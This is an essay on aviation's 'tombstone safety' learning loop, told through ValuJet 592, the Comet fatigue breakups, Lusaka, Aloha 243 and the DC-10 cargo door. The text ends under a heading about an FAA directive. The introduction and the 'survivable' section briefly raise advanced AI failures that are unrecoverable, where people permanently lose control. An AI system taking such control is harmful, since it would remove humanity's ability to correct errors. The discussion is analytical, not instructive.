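# Tombstone safety: how aviation learned from fatal crashes, and what happens to that method if an AI failure cannot be undone

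## What tombstone safety means and how a crash becomes a rule

Tombstone safety is the practice of making a safety change only after deaths have shown the need for it. The phrase is American, and people mostly use it to complain about the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that writes and enforces US flying rules. Their complaint is that nobody acts on a hazard that somebody knew about or could have found until an airliner crashes.

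The same habit is also a large part of why airlines became very safe. Investigators found out why crashes had happened and persuaded regulators to change the aircraft still in service. This learning loop runs from failure to investigation, recommendation, binding change and altered fleet, and flying continues afterwards. The loop needs evidence to examine and people left to examine it. Some people who worry about advanced AI doubt that its worst failures would leave either, so aviation's record also bears on an argument about AI.

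### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest use of the phrase that Popik traces in *Tombstone Agency* is from 1977 and refers to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. James B. King, who had joined the NTSB after watching it at work, wondered in a newspaper interview "whether this really has to be a tombstone agency."

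By the 1990s the name had passed to the FAA. In *FAA Recommendations*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader (1996), who had written the 1993 airline safety book *Collision Course* with Wesley J. Smith, reported that an official frustrated with the FAA had described it as operating under a "tombstone imperative". In the same column, Nader applies the variant "tombstone mentality" to the press, which he criticizes for "always waiting for crashes before investigating".

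The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 made the phrase famous. On 11 May 1996 the aircraft, a DC-9, caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff, killing all 110 people aboard, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*. Six weeks later Mary Schiavo, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose audits covered the FAA, testified before a House subcommittee. According to the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Safety* (1996), she explained the nickname by saying that "they wait for major loss of life before they will make a safety change". She did not claim to have coined it.

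In the more damaging part of her testimony, Schiavo said that whenever her office reported a problem, the FAA answered either that nobody had compromised safety or that there had never been a major crash. The second answer implies that a hazard does not count until it has killed people. Schiavo thought lack of money was a weak excuse, since the FAA had inspected ValuJet almost 5,000 times before the accident. She put more of the blame on poor judgment and on the FAA's duty at the time to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

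David Hinson, who ran the FAA, defended it at the same hearing by citing the accident rate. Fatal accidents had fallen from about one every 860,000 departures in 1978 to one every 1.82 million in 1995, while the number of passengers had more than doubled. Hinson and Schiavo could both be right, because learning from crashes would lower the overall rate, but a lower rate doesn't justify leaving a particular hazard in place until people die.

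Pilots have a kinder saying for the same pattern, that the rules are written in blood. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* treats both this saying and the "tombstone mentality" as common knowledge in aviation. The saying is kinder because it honours the people whose deaths led to a rule, while the nickname blames an agency for acting only after they died.

Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tried to measure whether the nickname is fair. They took the six accidents between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline lost 100 or more people, and built an index of FAA activity, such as inspections, fines and new rules, weighted by how much experts thought each improved safety. They compared the index for the twelve months before each crash with the twelve months after. It rose after all four crashes on American soil, by between 4.9% (USAir 427) and 267.6%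 (ValuJet). It fell after the two abroad, the Lockerbie bombing and a crash in Colombia.

Lutte and Bowen conclude that the FAA deserves its reputation. Their numbers support the claim that American crashes spur the agency to act, although ValuJet's huge percentage is partly due to a very low starting point. But the charge is that the FAA acts *only* after deaths, and a sample of only fatal crashes cannot test that, because it leaves out every hazard the agency dealt with in time. Testing the charge requires examining individual cases to find out who knew what, and when.

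### From wreckage to rule

ValuJet 592 passed through every stage of the loop, and at each stage a different body had the power to act.

**Evidence.** The aircraft had broken into small pieces in a swamp. Searchers in protective suits went into the toxic water for up to 20 minutes at a time, and over a month they recovered about 75% of the aircraft. They also found the flight data recorder, which logs what the aircraft did, and the cockpit voice recorder. Seat rails and floor beams had melted, so there had been an intense fire on board.

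The international rules for this stage are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, the country where an aircraft crashes must protect the evidence and open an investigation, run by an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send a representative. For accidents that draw wide attention, investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, the investigating country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The sole purpose of an investigation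 is to prevent future accidents and, as Uniting Aviation explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, it does not assign blame or liability.

ICAO sets the standard, but each country has to write it into its own law. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that countries had ended some investigations early or handed them to other organisations, so safety reports came late or never. Its council amended the annex to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028.

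**Cause.** In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and names one or more probable causes. It traced the ValuJet fire to chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when activated. ValuJet was carrying them as cargo in a "class D" hold, which had no smoke detector or extinguisher because it was designed to seal tightly and starve a fire of air. The seal could not starve this fire because the generators supplied it with oxygen.

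The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact With Terrain* gives three probable causes. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, failed to package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet failed to oversee SabreTech. The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D holds.

The third cause went back to 1988. That February, hydrogen peroxide leaked from its container in the hold of American Airlines Flight 132 and started a fire. The cabin floor turned hot and soft, but the aircraft landed at Nashville and all 126 people aboard got out, according to *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman*. Safety specialists call this a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did little or no harm. It was also a precursor, meaning it showed the same hazard as a later accident. That October the NTSB asked the FAA to require both smoke detection and extinguishers in every class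 D hold. The FAA at first declined, citing unwarranted costs, according to the NTSB's history of the issue. More than eight years after the Nashville fire, Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, told a House hearing that the ValuJet crew had no better means of detecting or fighting a fire than the 1988 crew. In its findings on the crash, the NTSB judged that Flight 592 "would likely not have crashed" if the FAA had adopted the 1988 recommendations.

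**Recommendation.** The NTSB can name the FAA as a cause of a crash, as it did after ValuJet, in which 110 people died, but it cannot order the agency to act. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states, "We can only make recommendations". After ValuJet, the NTSB asked the FAA again to act on class D holds, urging it to "expedite final rulemaking".

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it, adopt part of it or refuse. The department must give reasons for a refusal, and the board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedure for handling these recommendations. Urgent recommendations now get a reply within 30 days, and the FAA must tell the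 department's leadership when it reaches an impasse with the NTSB, including one over regulatory cost. The new order also softens the third option from the statute's "refuse" to "identify barriers".

The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024, across all kinds of transport, were successful. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, covers only the 1,396 recommendations the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of these as unacceptably handled or had replaced them after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three were labeled as having an unacceptable response, and fifteen had been waiting for more than a decade. The two counts cover different things, but both suggest that the FAA doesn't ignore the board and that a recommendation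 has less force than a rule.

Only the regulator can make a change compulsory. The FAA can order work on a particular type of aircraft or write a new rule for aircraft in general. Class D cargo holds were a category in design standards shared by many aircraft types, so the FAA wrote a rule. Its *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes*, issued on 17 February 1998, abolished class D for new designs and gave passenger aircraft with such holds until early 2001 to meet the detection and suppression standards of another class.

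The rule came 21 months after the crash, and the deadline for refitting the aircraft came nearly five years after it. By that deadline, more than twelve years had passed since the NTSB first requested the change. In the meantime, the FAA banned shipments of oxygen generators on passenger aircraft, which removed the most dangerous cargo but left the holds unchanged.

### Service bulletins and airworthiness directives

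When a fault lies in one type of aircraft, the process of turning a crash into a rule usually involves two similar-looking documents. The manufacturer issues a service bulletin, which advises owners to inspect or modify their aircraft, and the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order.

Under the federal regulation *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR, 2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A one-off defect in a single aircraft does not qualify. Anyone who flies an aircraft that does not comply with a directive commits a separate violation on each flight.

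A manufacturer's bulletin is not legally binding by itself. Private operators may generally treat one as optional, according to *FAR Decoded*, a guide from the flight-training company Angle of Attack. Bulletins and directives often list the same part numbers and the same repair, because the FAA can write a bulletin into a directive, which makes the advice law. If the two conflict, the directive takes precedence.

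It matters to the people on board whether a repair is mandatory and when it is due. A manufacturer can understand a fault, design a good repair and send instructions to every airline, and some aircraft may still fly unrepaired for months without anyone breaking a rule. This was the central issue in the DC-10 cargo door case of the 1970s.

### Why the investigator does not write the rules

Congress deliberately gave the job of finding faults to a body that cannot fix them. It set up the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967, then removed it in 1974, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department, through the FAA, writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. An accident may expose a failure in either, and investigators who worked for the department would then be judging their own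 employer.

*Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), a history thesis, describes how investigators and regulators responded to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974 and killed all 92 people aboard. The pilots had descended too early. They and the controllers had interpreted the same clearance differently, and the FAA had known for several years that its terminology was ambiguous. The NTSB held the crew mainly responsible, but it also named the FAA's inaction as a contributing factor and made 14 recommendations. By December 1975 the FAA had required every airliner to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

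Woolard goes further and calls the separation of the two bodies necessary for the long fall in American accident rates. That is hard to establish, since engines, navigation and training also improved over the same decades. But the narrower case for separation holds up well. The ValuJet and TWA reports both publicly blamed the regulator, and a regulator investigating itself would have had strong reason to blame only the contractor or the crew.

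A drawback of separating the NTSB from the FAA is that they can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would save lives, while the FAA has to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs.

### Two meanings of "survivable"

Accident investigators call a crash survivable if the forces stayed within what a body can take and enough of the cabin held together for the people on board to live through it. Annex 13 reports therefore cover "survival aspects". The ValuJet 592 crash was not survivable.

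"Survivable" can also describe the society around the crash, and in that sense ValuJet 592 was survivable. Everyone aboard died, but the NTSB could still search the swamp, Congress could still hold hearings and the FAA could still change its position. A failure is recoverable, however deadly, if it leaves society able to find the cause and change what it does next. After an unrecoverable failure, no one can correct the error, because the people who could are dead or have permanently lost control. Every crash in aviation's history has been recoverable, so the learning loop has never had to work after an unrecoverable failure.

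Asking what people knew before a crash and what the deaths added helps separate the cases in which deaths taught something from those in which they only forced a decision. The NTSB had known since 1988 that a fire in a class D cargo hold could burn through to the cabin, and it had already named the remedy. The crash did reveal new facts about how a contractor had packed and labelled the generators. On the missing detectors and extinguishers, its main effect was that, after 110 deaths and heavy press coverage, the FAA was willing to require the change it had rejected.

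## The Comet breakups of 1954: a failure that testing had missed

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In early 1954, less than two years after it entered service, two Comets broke apart in the air within three months. Engineers learned something from these crashes that almost none of them had believed, whereas the ValuJet fire forced a decision about a hazard that investigators had already described. De Havilland, the British maker, had tested the Comet's cabin harder than any rule required, and the result had misled the company.

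### Two crashes in three months

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the findings of Lord Cohen, the judge who led the public inquiry into both crashes. The Comet began flying passengers for the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the cabin pressure was about 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, roughly 50% more than the usual difference.

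On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed towards 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew broke off in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, and all 35 people aboard died.

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger services at once. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set British design standards, looked for a cause. It had very little wreckage, so it listed what might have gone wrong: vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wings, a weak window panel, an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers modified the aircraft to guard against one possibility after another, and fitted steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though no blade ever had. Lord Brabazon, the board's chairman,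 wrote that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Nobody suspected the cabin, so the engineers did not strengthen it.

On 5 March a separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, told the minister that no one had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash, but recommended that the Comet return to normal service once the modifications were complete. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, G-ALYY, or Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples as it neared 35,000 feet on a South African Airways flight from Rome to Cairo. All 21 people aboard died. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and within four days the government had withdrawn the type's certificate of airworthiness.

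Cohen blamed nobody for the return to service, reasoning that experts had dealt with every danger they could think of and that no country routinely grounded a type after one unexplained accident. His reasoning fairly describes the custom of the time but does little to justify it, because a long list of modifications makes an aircraft safer only if one of them addresses the real cause. The Air Safety Board had also warned that the Elba crash might share a cause with an earlier one in May 1953, when a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta and 43 people died. An Indian court had blamed the storm, and Cohen saw no reason to disagree.

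The Naples crash did give investigators new information. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of the climb, and Yoke Yoke had done so after modifications that seemed to rule out many other explanations. According to Cohen, this was the main reason investigators turned their attention to the cabin. But they could have run the test that followed in January, before the second crash, if anyone had doubted the cabin.

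### How a cabin wears out

Metal can carry a heavy steady load for years and still break under a lighter load that is applied and removed thousands of times. Engineers call this fatigue. Each repetition lengthens a tiny crack, until the remaining metal is too weak and breaks all at once. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. In a pressurised airliner each flight is one repetition, because the cabin skin stretches as the aircraft climbs and relaxes as it descends. Windows increase the stress because tension in the skin has to pass around the opening, and it is most intense near the corners.

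Engineers had studied fatigue for a century before the Comet. They began testing wings under repeated loads around 1950, after gusts had cracked the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. A cabin seemed less at risk, since its pressure rises and falls only once a flight. Cohen found that until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, nobody had realised that a cabin might need more protection against fatigue than the ordinary strength tests gave it. Nevil Shute had already imagined fatigue bringing down an airliner, though. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that Sir Lionel Heald, the government's counsel, opened the inquiry by citing Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose scientist hero predicts such a crash.

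### The tank at Farnborough

Sir Arnold Hall ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April he decided to test a whole Comet cabin under repeated loads. His staff took G-ALYU, or Yoke Uncle, out of service, enclosed its cabin in a tank, and filled both with water at the same time. Then they pumped extra water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of flight, released the pressure, and repeated the cycle. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, but water hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split without much violence and leave the evidence in place.

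Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. The metallurgist Withey explained in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019) that the apparatus could reproduce a two-hour flight in five minutes. After about every thousand simulated flights, the staff raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above normal, to check the cabin's strength.

Yoke Uncle had made about 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the water tank. After about 1,830 more simulated flights there, its cabin burst during one of the strength checks. The split had started at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had stained the metal there, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before the cabin burst.

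| Cabin | Pressurisations before it failed | Highest pressure it had ever held |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 | 2 times normal |
| Yoke Uncle, in service and in the tank | about 3,060 | 1⅓ times normal |
| Yoke Peter, lost off Elba | 1,290 | 1⅓ times normal |
| Yoke Yoke, lost near Naples | 900 | 1⅓ times normal |

Both of the lost aircraft had passed the same check at 11 pounds per square inch about two months before they broke up, because a cabin that is close to failing can still hold extra pressure once.

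Yoke Uncle had lasted more than twice as long as Yoke Peter and more than three times as long as Yoke Yoke, so it was not obvious that the tank test had explained the crashes. Percy Walker, who led the structures department at Farnborough, gave two reasons to think it had. First, the tank left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing, so 3,060 flights there might equal about 2,500 in service. Second, cabins built from the same drawings wear out at different rates. Experience suggested that, at high stress, the longest-lived might survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived, and the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three.

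Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, still doubted that fatigue was the cause. He thought that if Yoke Uncle's life was about average, two other Comets were unlikely to have failed at around 1,000 flights. But one test cannot show what the average is, and Tye could not name another cause. He accepted that fatigue would become the most probable explanation if investigators ruled out everything else.

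The wreckage made the case much stronger. Smears of cabin paint on Yoke Peter's wings showed that the wings were still whole when pieces of the cabin struck them, so the cabin had burst first. In August 1954 an Italian fishing boat, trawling back along the flight path, brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for the direction finder's aerials. The break had started in this piece, and the metal at the edge of a bolt hole beside the rear window showed signs of fatigue. Yoke Yoke lay more than 3,000 feet down, too deep to recover, and Cohen said only that it was "at least possible" that the two crashes had the same cause.

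### Where the crack began

After the tank failure, Hall's staff glued strain gauges around Yoke Uncle's windows. From the readings they estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin, two-thirds of the stress that would break the metal. De Havilland had calculated 28,000. Cohen's technical advisers pointed out that de Havilland's figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, so the two figures did not strictly conflict. But fatigue cracks start where the stress peaks, and de Havilland, which trusted tests more than calculations, had not tried to calculate the peak.

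Cohen thought the crack on Yoke Peter probably started at the bolt hole. He could not exclude the opposite corner of the same window, where a reinforcing plate had cracked during manufacture and workers had drilled a small hole at each end of the crack to stop it spreading. He did not think it mattered much which corner was the origin. In his view, the stress around the openings was so high that some ordinary imperfection was bound to start a crack.

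Withey agrees that the cracks began at the bolt hole but puts more weight on how the hole was made. Under an electron microscope, a replica of the broken surface showed what was probably a manufacturing flaw, reaching about 1.5 millimetres into the skin. The hole was about 90 millimetres from the window, well away from the highest stress. Cracks spread from it in both directions beneath a reinforcing plate, where inspectors could not see them. The skin failed when the forward crack reached the window.

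To see whether so small a flaw could have grown fast enough, Withey used a formula from 1963 called the Paris law:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = A(\Delta K)^m, \qquad \Delta K = \Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the crack, $N$ is the number of flights, and $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in stress on each flight. $A$ and $m$ describe the metal. Withey estimated them from the tank tests of two retired Comets, Yoke Uncle and G-ALYR. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports the crack measurements from G-ALYR. The estimate of $m$ for the Comet's alloy was 5. With these values, a crack takes 1,272 flights to grow from 1.5 millimetres to the fatal length of 165 millimetres, which is close to the 1,290 flights Yoke Peter had made before it broke up.

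The match is closer than the method's precision justifies, because with an exponent of 5, a small change in the assumed stress greatly changes the calculated life. Withey calculated a stress of 128 megapascals for the general skin, but the Farnborough gauges had measured about 69, which would give a life of nearly 28,000 flights. The calculation does show that a hidden flaw of this size could plausibly have destroyed the aircraft in the time it had flown.

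The popular explanation for the Comet crashes is that the windows were too square, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* largely follows it. Withey objects that cracks at the window rivets tended to stop at the window or slow down as they grew away from it, which would have given the cabin a life of more than 5,000 flights. The next model, the Comet 2, offers some support for this. It had rounded windows, but its fuselage still cracked from rivet holes in pressure tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*. But Yoke Uncle did fail from a rivet hole at a window corner, after 3,060 flights. So the corners were dangerous, but rounding them would not have been enough while the riveting left small cracks across the skin.

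### Why de Havilland's test misled it

British rules required a cabin to hold 1⅓ times its normal pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its normal pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin which survived this test undamaged would never fail from fatigue at normal pressure.

By 1953 the board was drafting a fatigue requirement for cabins, so de Havilland took a 26-foot nose section that it had already used for strength tests and pressurised it another 16,000 times. The test ended in September, after about 18,000 pressurisations in all, when a crack spread from the corner of a window. The margin seemed ample, because de Havilland wanted the Comet to last 10,000 flights and no Comet had made more than about 800 by that summer.

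De Havilland's extra care over strength had made its fatigue evidence unreliable, because the strength tests changed the specimen. At double pressure most of the skin stretched elastically, but the metal at the window corners went past its elastic limit and stayed slightly stretched. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin shrank to its old size and squeezed these spots. Ordinary pressure then had to overcome the squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak stress on each cycle was much lower than in a new aircraft. (Cohen's advisers explained the effect this way, as a relief of stress, while the FAA describes it as cold-working, a change in the metal itself.) No Comet in service had ever held double pressure, so none had this protection.

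The nose section was also an imperfect copy. A stiff bulkhead closed its open end, near the critical windows, and may have altered the stress around them. De Havilland also tested only one specimen. Fatigue lives could vary by nine to one, so a section that lasted 18,000 cycles might have been unusually good, and the weakest cabin of the same design might have lasted 2,000. The board's draft rule partly allowed for this variation by specifying 15,000 cycles at 1¼ times normal pressure, but De Havilland ran its 16,000 at normal pressure.

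Robert Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life. He had thought the margin was large enough to allow for this effect, and Cohen found his judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

Four months before the Elba crash, de Havilland watched a Comet cabin fail from fatigue at a window corner during a test. The FAA holds that the Comet had no precursors because so much about it was new, but this is too generous, since a test result can be a precursor, just as an accident can. The company knew how the cabin would eventually break but was wrong about when, and its estimate was corrected only after 56 people had died.

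### Fail-safe design and the Lusaka crash

The narrow lesson became a rule fairly quickly. While the inquiry was still sitting, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins. It wanted at least two airframes of each new type tested, one for strength and one for fatigue. Under British requirements from July 1956, the fatigue test had to use a complete cabin that "has not been used previously for strength test work". By October 1958, the redesigned Comet 4 was carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

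A broader change in design took longer to prove effective. The Comet was a *safe-life* design, meaning its makers estimated how long the structure would last without serious cracks and planned to repair or replace it before then. This works only if the estimate is right. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how manufacturers of airliners adopted *fail-safe* design in the late 1950s. A fail-safe structure has more than one path for each load, so if one member breaks, the others can carry its load until the damage is found. The Comet lacked this backup. Its skin could have survived a long, obvious crack midway between the weak points in its frames, but not a crack along the line of those points, because it had no straps there to stop the tear.

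Fail-safe design assumes that an inspector will find the damage while the rest of the structure still holds. On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air lost its entire right horizontal stabiliser, half of the small rear wing that keeps an aircraft level, as it approached Lusaka, Zambia, to land. The aircraft had flown about 47,600 of its intended 60,000 hours. A fatigue crack had grown from a fastener hole in the top of the stabiliser's rear spar, which had a second load path in case of such a failure.

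Boeing had expected any cracks to appear in the lugs that attached the stabiliser, so inspectors concentrated on those. The recommended inspection of the stabiliser took less than half an hour, which suggests that it was only visual. Inspectors could not have seen a partial crack in the upper part of the spar. Once that part had broken through, the damage was visible, but the remaining structure could not carry the load until the next inspection.

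This crash also followed a missed test. Boeing had stiffened the stabiliser on heavier versions of the 707 by replacing much of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The rules of the time did not require a full-scale fatigue test of the modified part, and Boeing did not run one. When engineers tested a modified stabiliser after the crash, it broke in the same way. Regulators had let manufacturers rely on tests of an earlier, similar design. They no longer allow this practice, known as grandfathering.

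### Damage tolerance and Aloha 243

By the time of Lusaka, the US Air Force had moved to a stricter approach. In December 1969 one of its F-111 bombers lost a wing after only 107 hours in the air, because a flaw more than two centimetres long had gone unnoticed when the wing's pivot fitting was made. From 1974, under an approach called *damage tolerance*, the Air Force required designers to assume that a new aircraft already contained cracks, calculate how fast these would grow, and show that inspectors would have time to find them. For some structures the assumed crack at a fastener hole was 1.27 millimetres, close in size to the flaw that Withey later found on Yoke Peter.

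Airliner standards also came to include damage tolerance, and regulators added special inspections for older aircraft after the Lusaka crash. The underlying calculations usually modeled a main crack growing through otherwise sound metal, but in an old aircraft the surrounding metal may be cracked too.

On 28 April 1988 Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 on a short trip between Hawaiian islands, lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof and upper walls at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, according to the University of Illinois' *Fatigue Failure Examples*, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui. The aircraft had made 89,680 landings in 19 years, many after flights too short to bring the cabin to full pressure.

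Boeing joined the 737's skin panels with both glue and rivets. It relied on the glue to spread the load, so it accepted thin skins and rivet holes whose countersinks left a sharp edge. On early aircraft the glue sometimes bonded badly. Moisture got in, the joint corroded and separated, and the rivets had to carry the load alone. Small fatigue cracks then formed at many holes along the same row, and once they began to join, a long section of the joint gave way at once. Straps bonded inside the skin should have confined the tear to a small flap and let the air out gradually, but they had come unglued too.

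The sociologist John Downer has called Aloha 243 an "epistemic accident", one that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen because it came from a mistaken belief that everyone had good grounds to hold. Such accidents matter because they would keep happening however diligent people were, but Aloha is a poor example. Boeing knew about the bonding trouble by 1972, when it abandoned the process. It issued service bulletins about the joints in 1972, 1974 and 1987, and the FAA issued an airworthiness directive in 1987. These documents asked airlines to inspect the joints regularly and repair them where necessary. Wanhill and colleagues conclude that Aloha's maintenance was inadequate and that proper inspections could have found the cracks.

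The danger of many small cracks was also known. The fatigue specialist Tom Swift had discussed it less than a year before the 737 accident, in a 1987 paper that also reanalysed the Comet. The failure on Yoke Peter probably started at a countersunk hole that left a sharp edge in the skin, the same detail that started the cracks on the 737.

Downer's idea fits part of what happened. Boeing expected that a tear inspectors missed would still end in a controlled loss of pressure, but it did not, because the straps came loose along with the joint. Engineers had not fully worked out how a fail-safe structure behaves once its backups have aged too. This explains why the damage was so great, but there were cracks to join up only because the airline had not properly carried out inspections that Boeing had been recommending for years. The first Comet breakup is closer to Downer's idea, though even there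 Harper had noticed the effect that made the test unreliable.

After Aloha, manufacturers, airlines and regulators set up programmes to control corrosion and to look for *widespread fatigue damage*, meaning cracks at many places at once. They also became somewhat less confident that an aircraft could be inspected and patched indefinitely. In 2011, 23 years after the accident, the FAA introduced a *limit of validity* for airliners above 75,000 pounds. Manufacturers must use full-scale fatigue tests to establish when widespread damage would begin, and the result limits how long the aircraft's maintenance programme can be relied on to keep its structure safe. Large airliners in effect have a safe life again, the principle that failed on the Comet. As with the Comet, the length of that life depends on whether a laboratory specimen wears out in the same way as aircraft in service.

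## The DC-10 cargo door, 1972 to 1974: a warning without deaths that was not made binding

The maker and the regulator of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had a much clearer warning than anyone had before the Comet crashes, when almost nobody believed that an airliner's cabin could wear out so soon. In June 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 in flight, and everyone on board survived. Within four weeks investigators had described the defect and recommended remedies. The FAA did not order the repair and left the manufacturer to recommend it. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost the same door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

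### How the door could look locked when it was not

The DC-10 was a wide-body airliner with an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. The door of its rear cargo hold opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside the aircraft would force it open if the latches did not hold.

Closing the door took two steps. First, an electric actuator, a motor-driven rod, turned four hooks on the door around rollers on the sill. The hooks had to travel slightly past their point of balance, a position engineers call "over center", so that pressure on the door could not turn them back. If they stopped short, the load passed through the hooks to the actuator, and only the two bolts on the actuator's bracket resisted it.

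Next, a baggage handler pulled down a handle on the outside. The handle slid a locking pin behind each hook and closed a small vent door set into the cargo door. If the hooks had stopped short, they should have blocked the pins, jamming the handle and keeping the vent open so that air escaped and the aircraft could not pressurise. Pulling the handle down also worked a switch that turned off a warning light in the cockpit.

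Ground staff and pilots therefore relied on a stowed handle, a closed vent and an unlit warning light, all of which depended on one linkage that could bend. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973) describes tests at the manufacturer in which a force of about 120 pounds stowed the handle with the pins still out. The tube carrying the pins flexed, the vent closed, and the end of the tube touched the arm of the warning switch. Moving that arm less than an eighth of an inch was enough to put out the light.

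Even an open vent gave less protection than its designers intended. In another test, a nylon baggage curtain sealed the vent well enough for the aircraft to hold about 5 pounds per square inch. McDonnell Douglas estimated that a pressure of about 4.5 pounds per square inch would have broken the actuator bolts on the aircraft in the 1972 accident.

### Why the floor collapsed

A DC-10 could fly without a cargo door, but losing one in flight could destroy the cabin floor. In normal flight, the cabin and the hold below it are at about the same pressure, so the floor carries little more than the weight of seats and people. When the door came off, air rushed out of the hold, and the vents between the cabin and the hold were too small for the cabin air to follow quickly. The higher pressure in the cabin pushed down on the floor. A difference of 5 pounds per square inch puts 720 pounds on every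 square foot. The floor's supports failed, and the floor dropped into the hold.

McDonnell Douglas had run the control cables for the tail and the tail engine through the beams of that floor. The flight control cables moved the rudder, the horizontal stabiliser and the elevators, which raise and lower the nose. The designers had duplicated the flight controls in case one set failed, but a collapse of the floor could cut both sets.

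### American Airlines 96

On the evening of 12 June 1972, American Airlines Flight 96 was loading at Detroit for the trip to Buffalo. The agent closing the rear cargo door couldn't push the handle down, so he forced it with his knee. The vent door still didn't close properly, but the aircraft left with 67 people aboard. The cargo door came off at 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario.

Part of the floor at the back of the cabin fell into the hold, and two flight attendants were thrown down with it. Both left-hand elevator cables parted, the rudder jammed, and the pilots lost control of the tail engine. The right-hand elevator cables held, although the pilots had to pull harder than usual. They used the two wing engines to help steer and landed back at Detroit about twenty minutes after the door came off. Eleven people had minor injuries. (The FAA, in its later summary of the flight, wrongly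 reports none.)

By May 1972 three airlines had told McDonnell Douglas that the electric actuators sometimes failed to work the latches. On 30 May, thirteen days before the accident, the company issued a service bulletin advising heavier wiring, which would give the motors more power. It cited flight delays, since staff had to work the latches by hand whenever a motor failed. American had not yet changed the wiring and was not required to.

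The NTSB sent the FAA two safety recommendations on 6 July. In A-72-97, it asked for a lock that made it physically impossible to stow the handle and close the vent unless the pins were fully engaged. In A-72-98, it asked for vents between the cabin and the rear hold, to protect the floor if the hold suddenly lost pressure. It reasoned that such a loss "for any reason should not jeopardize the safety of the flight". The second measure would therefore protect the aircraft even if the lock failed.

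John Shaffer, who ran the FAA, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes in two of the manufacturer's bulletins within 300 hours. He was considering further changes to the lock but doubted that complete venting of the floor was feasible, and he did not promise to order anything.

### The directive the FAA held back

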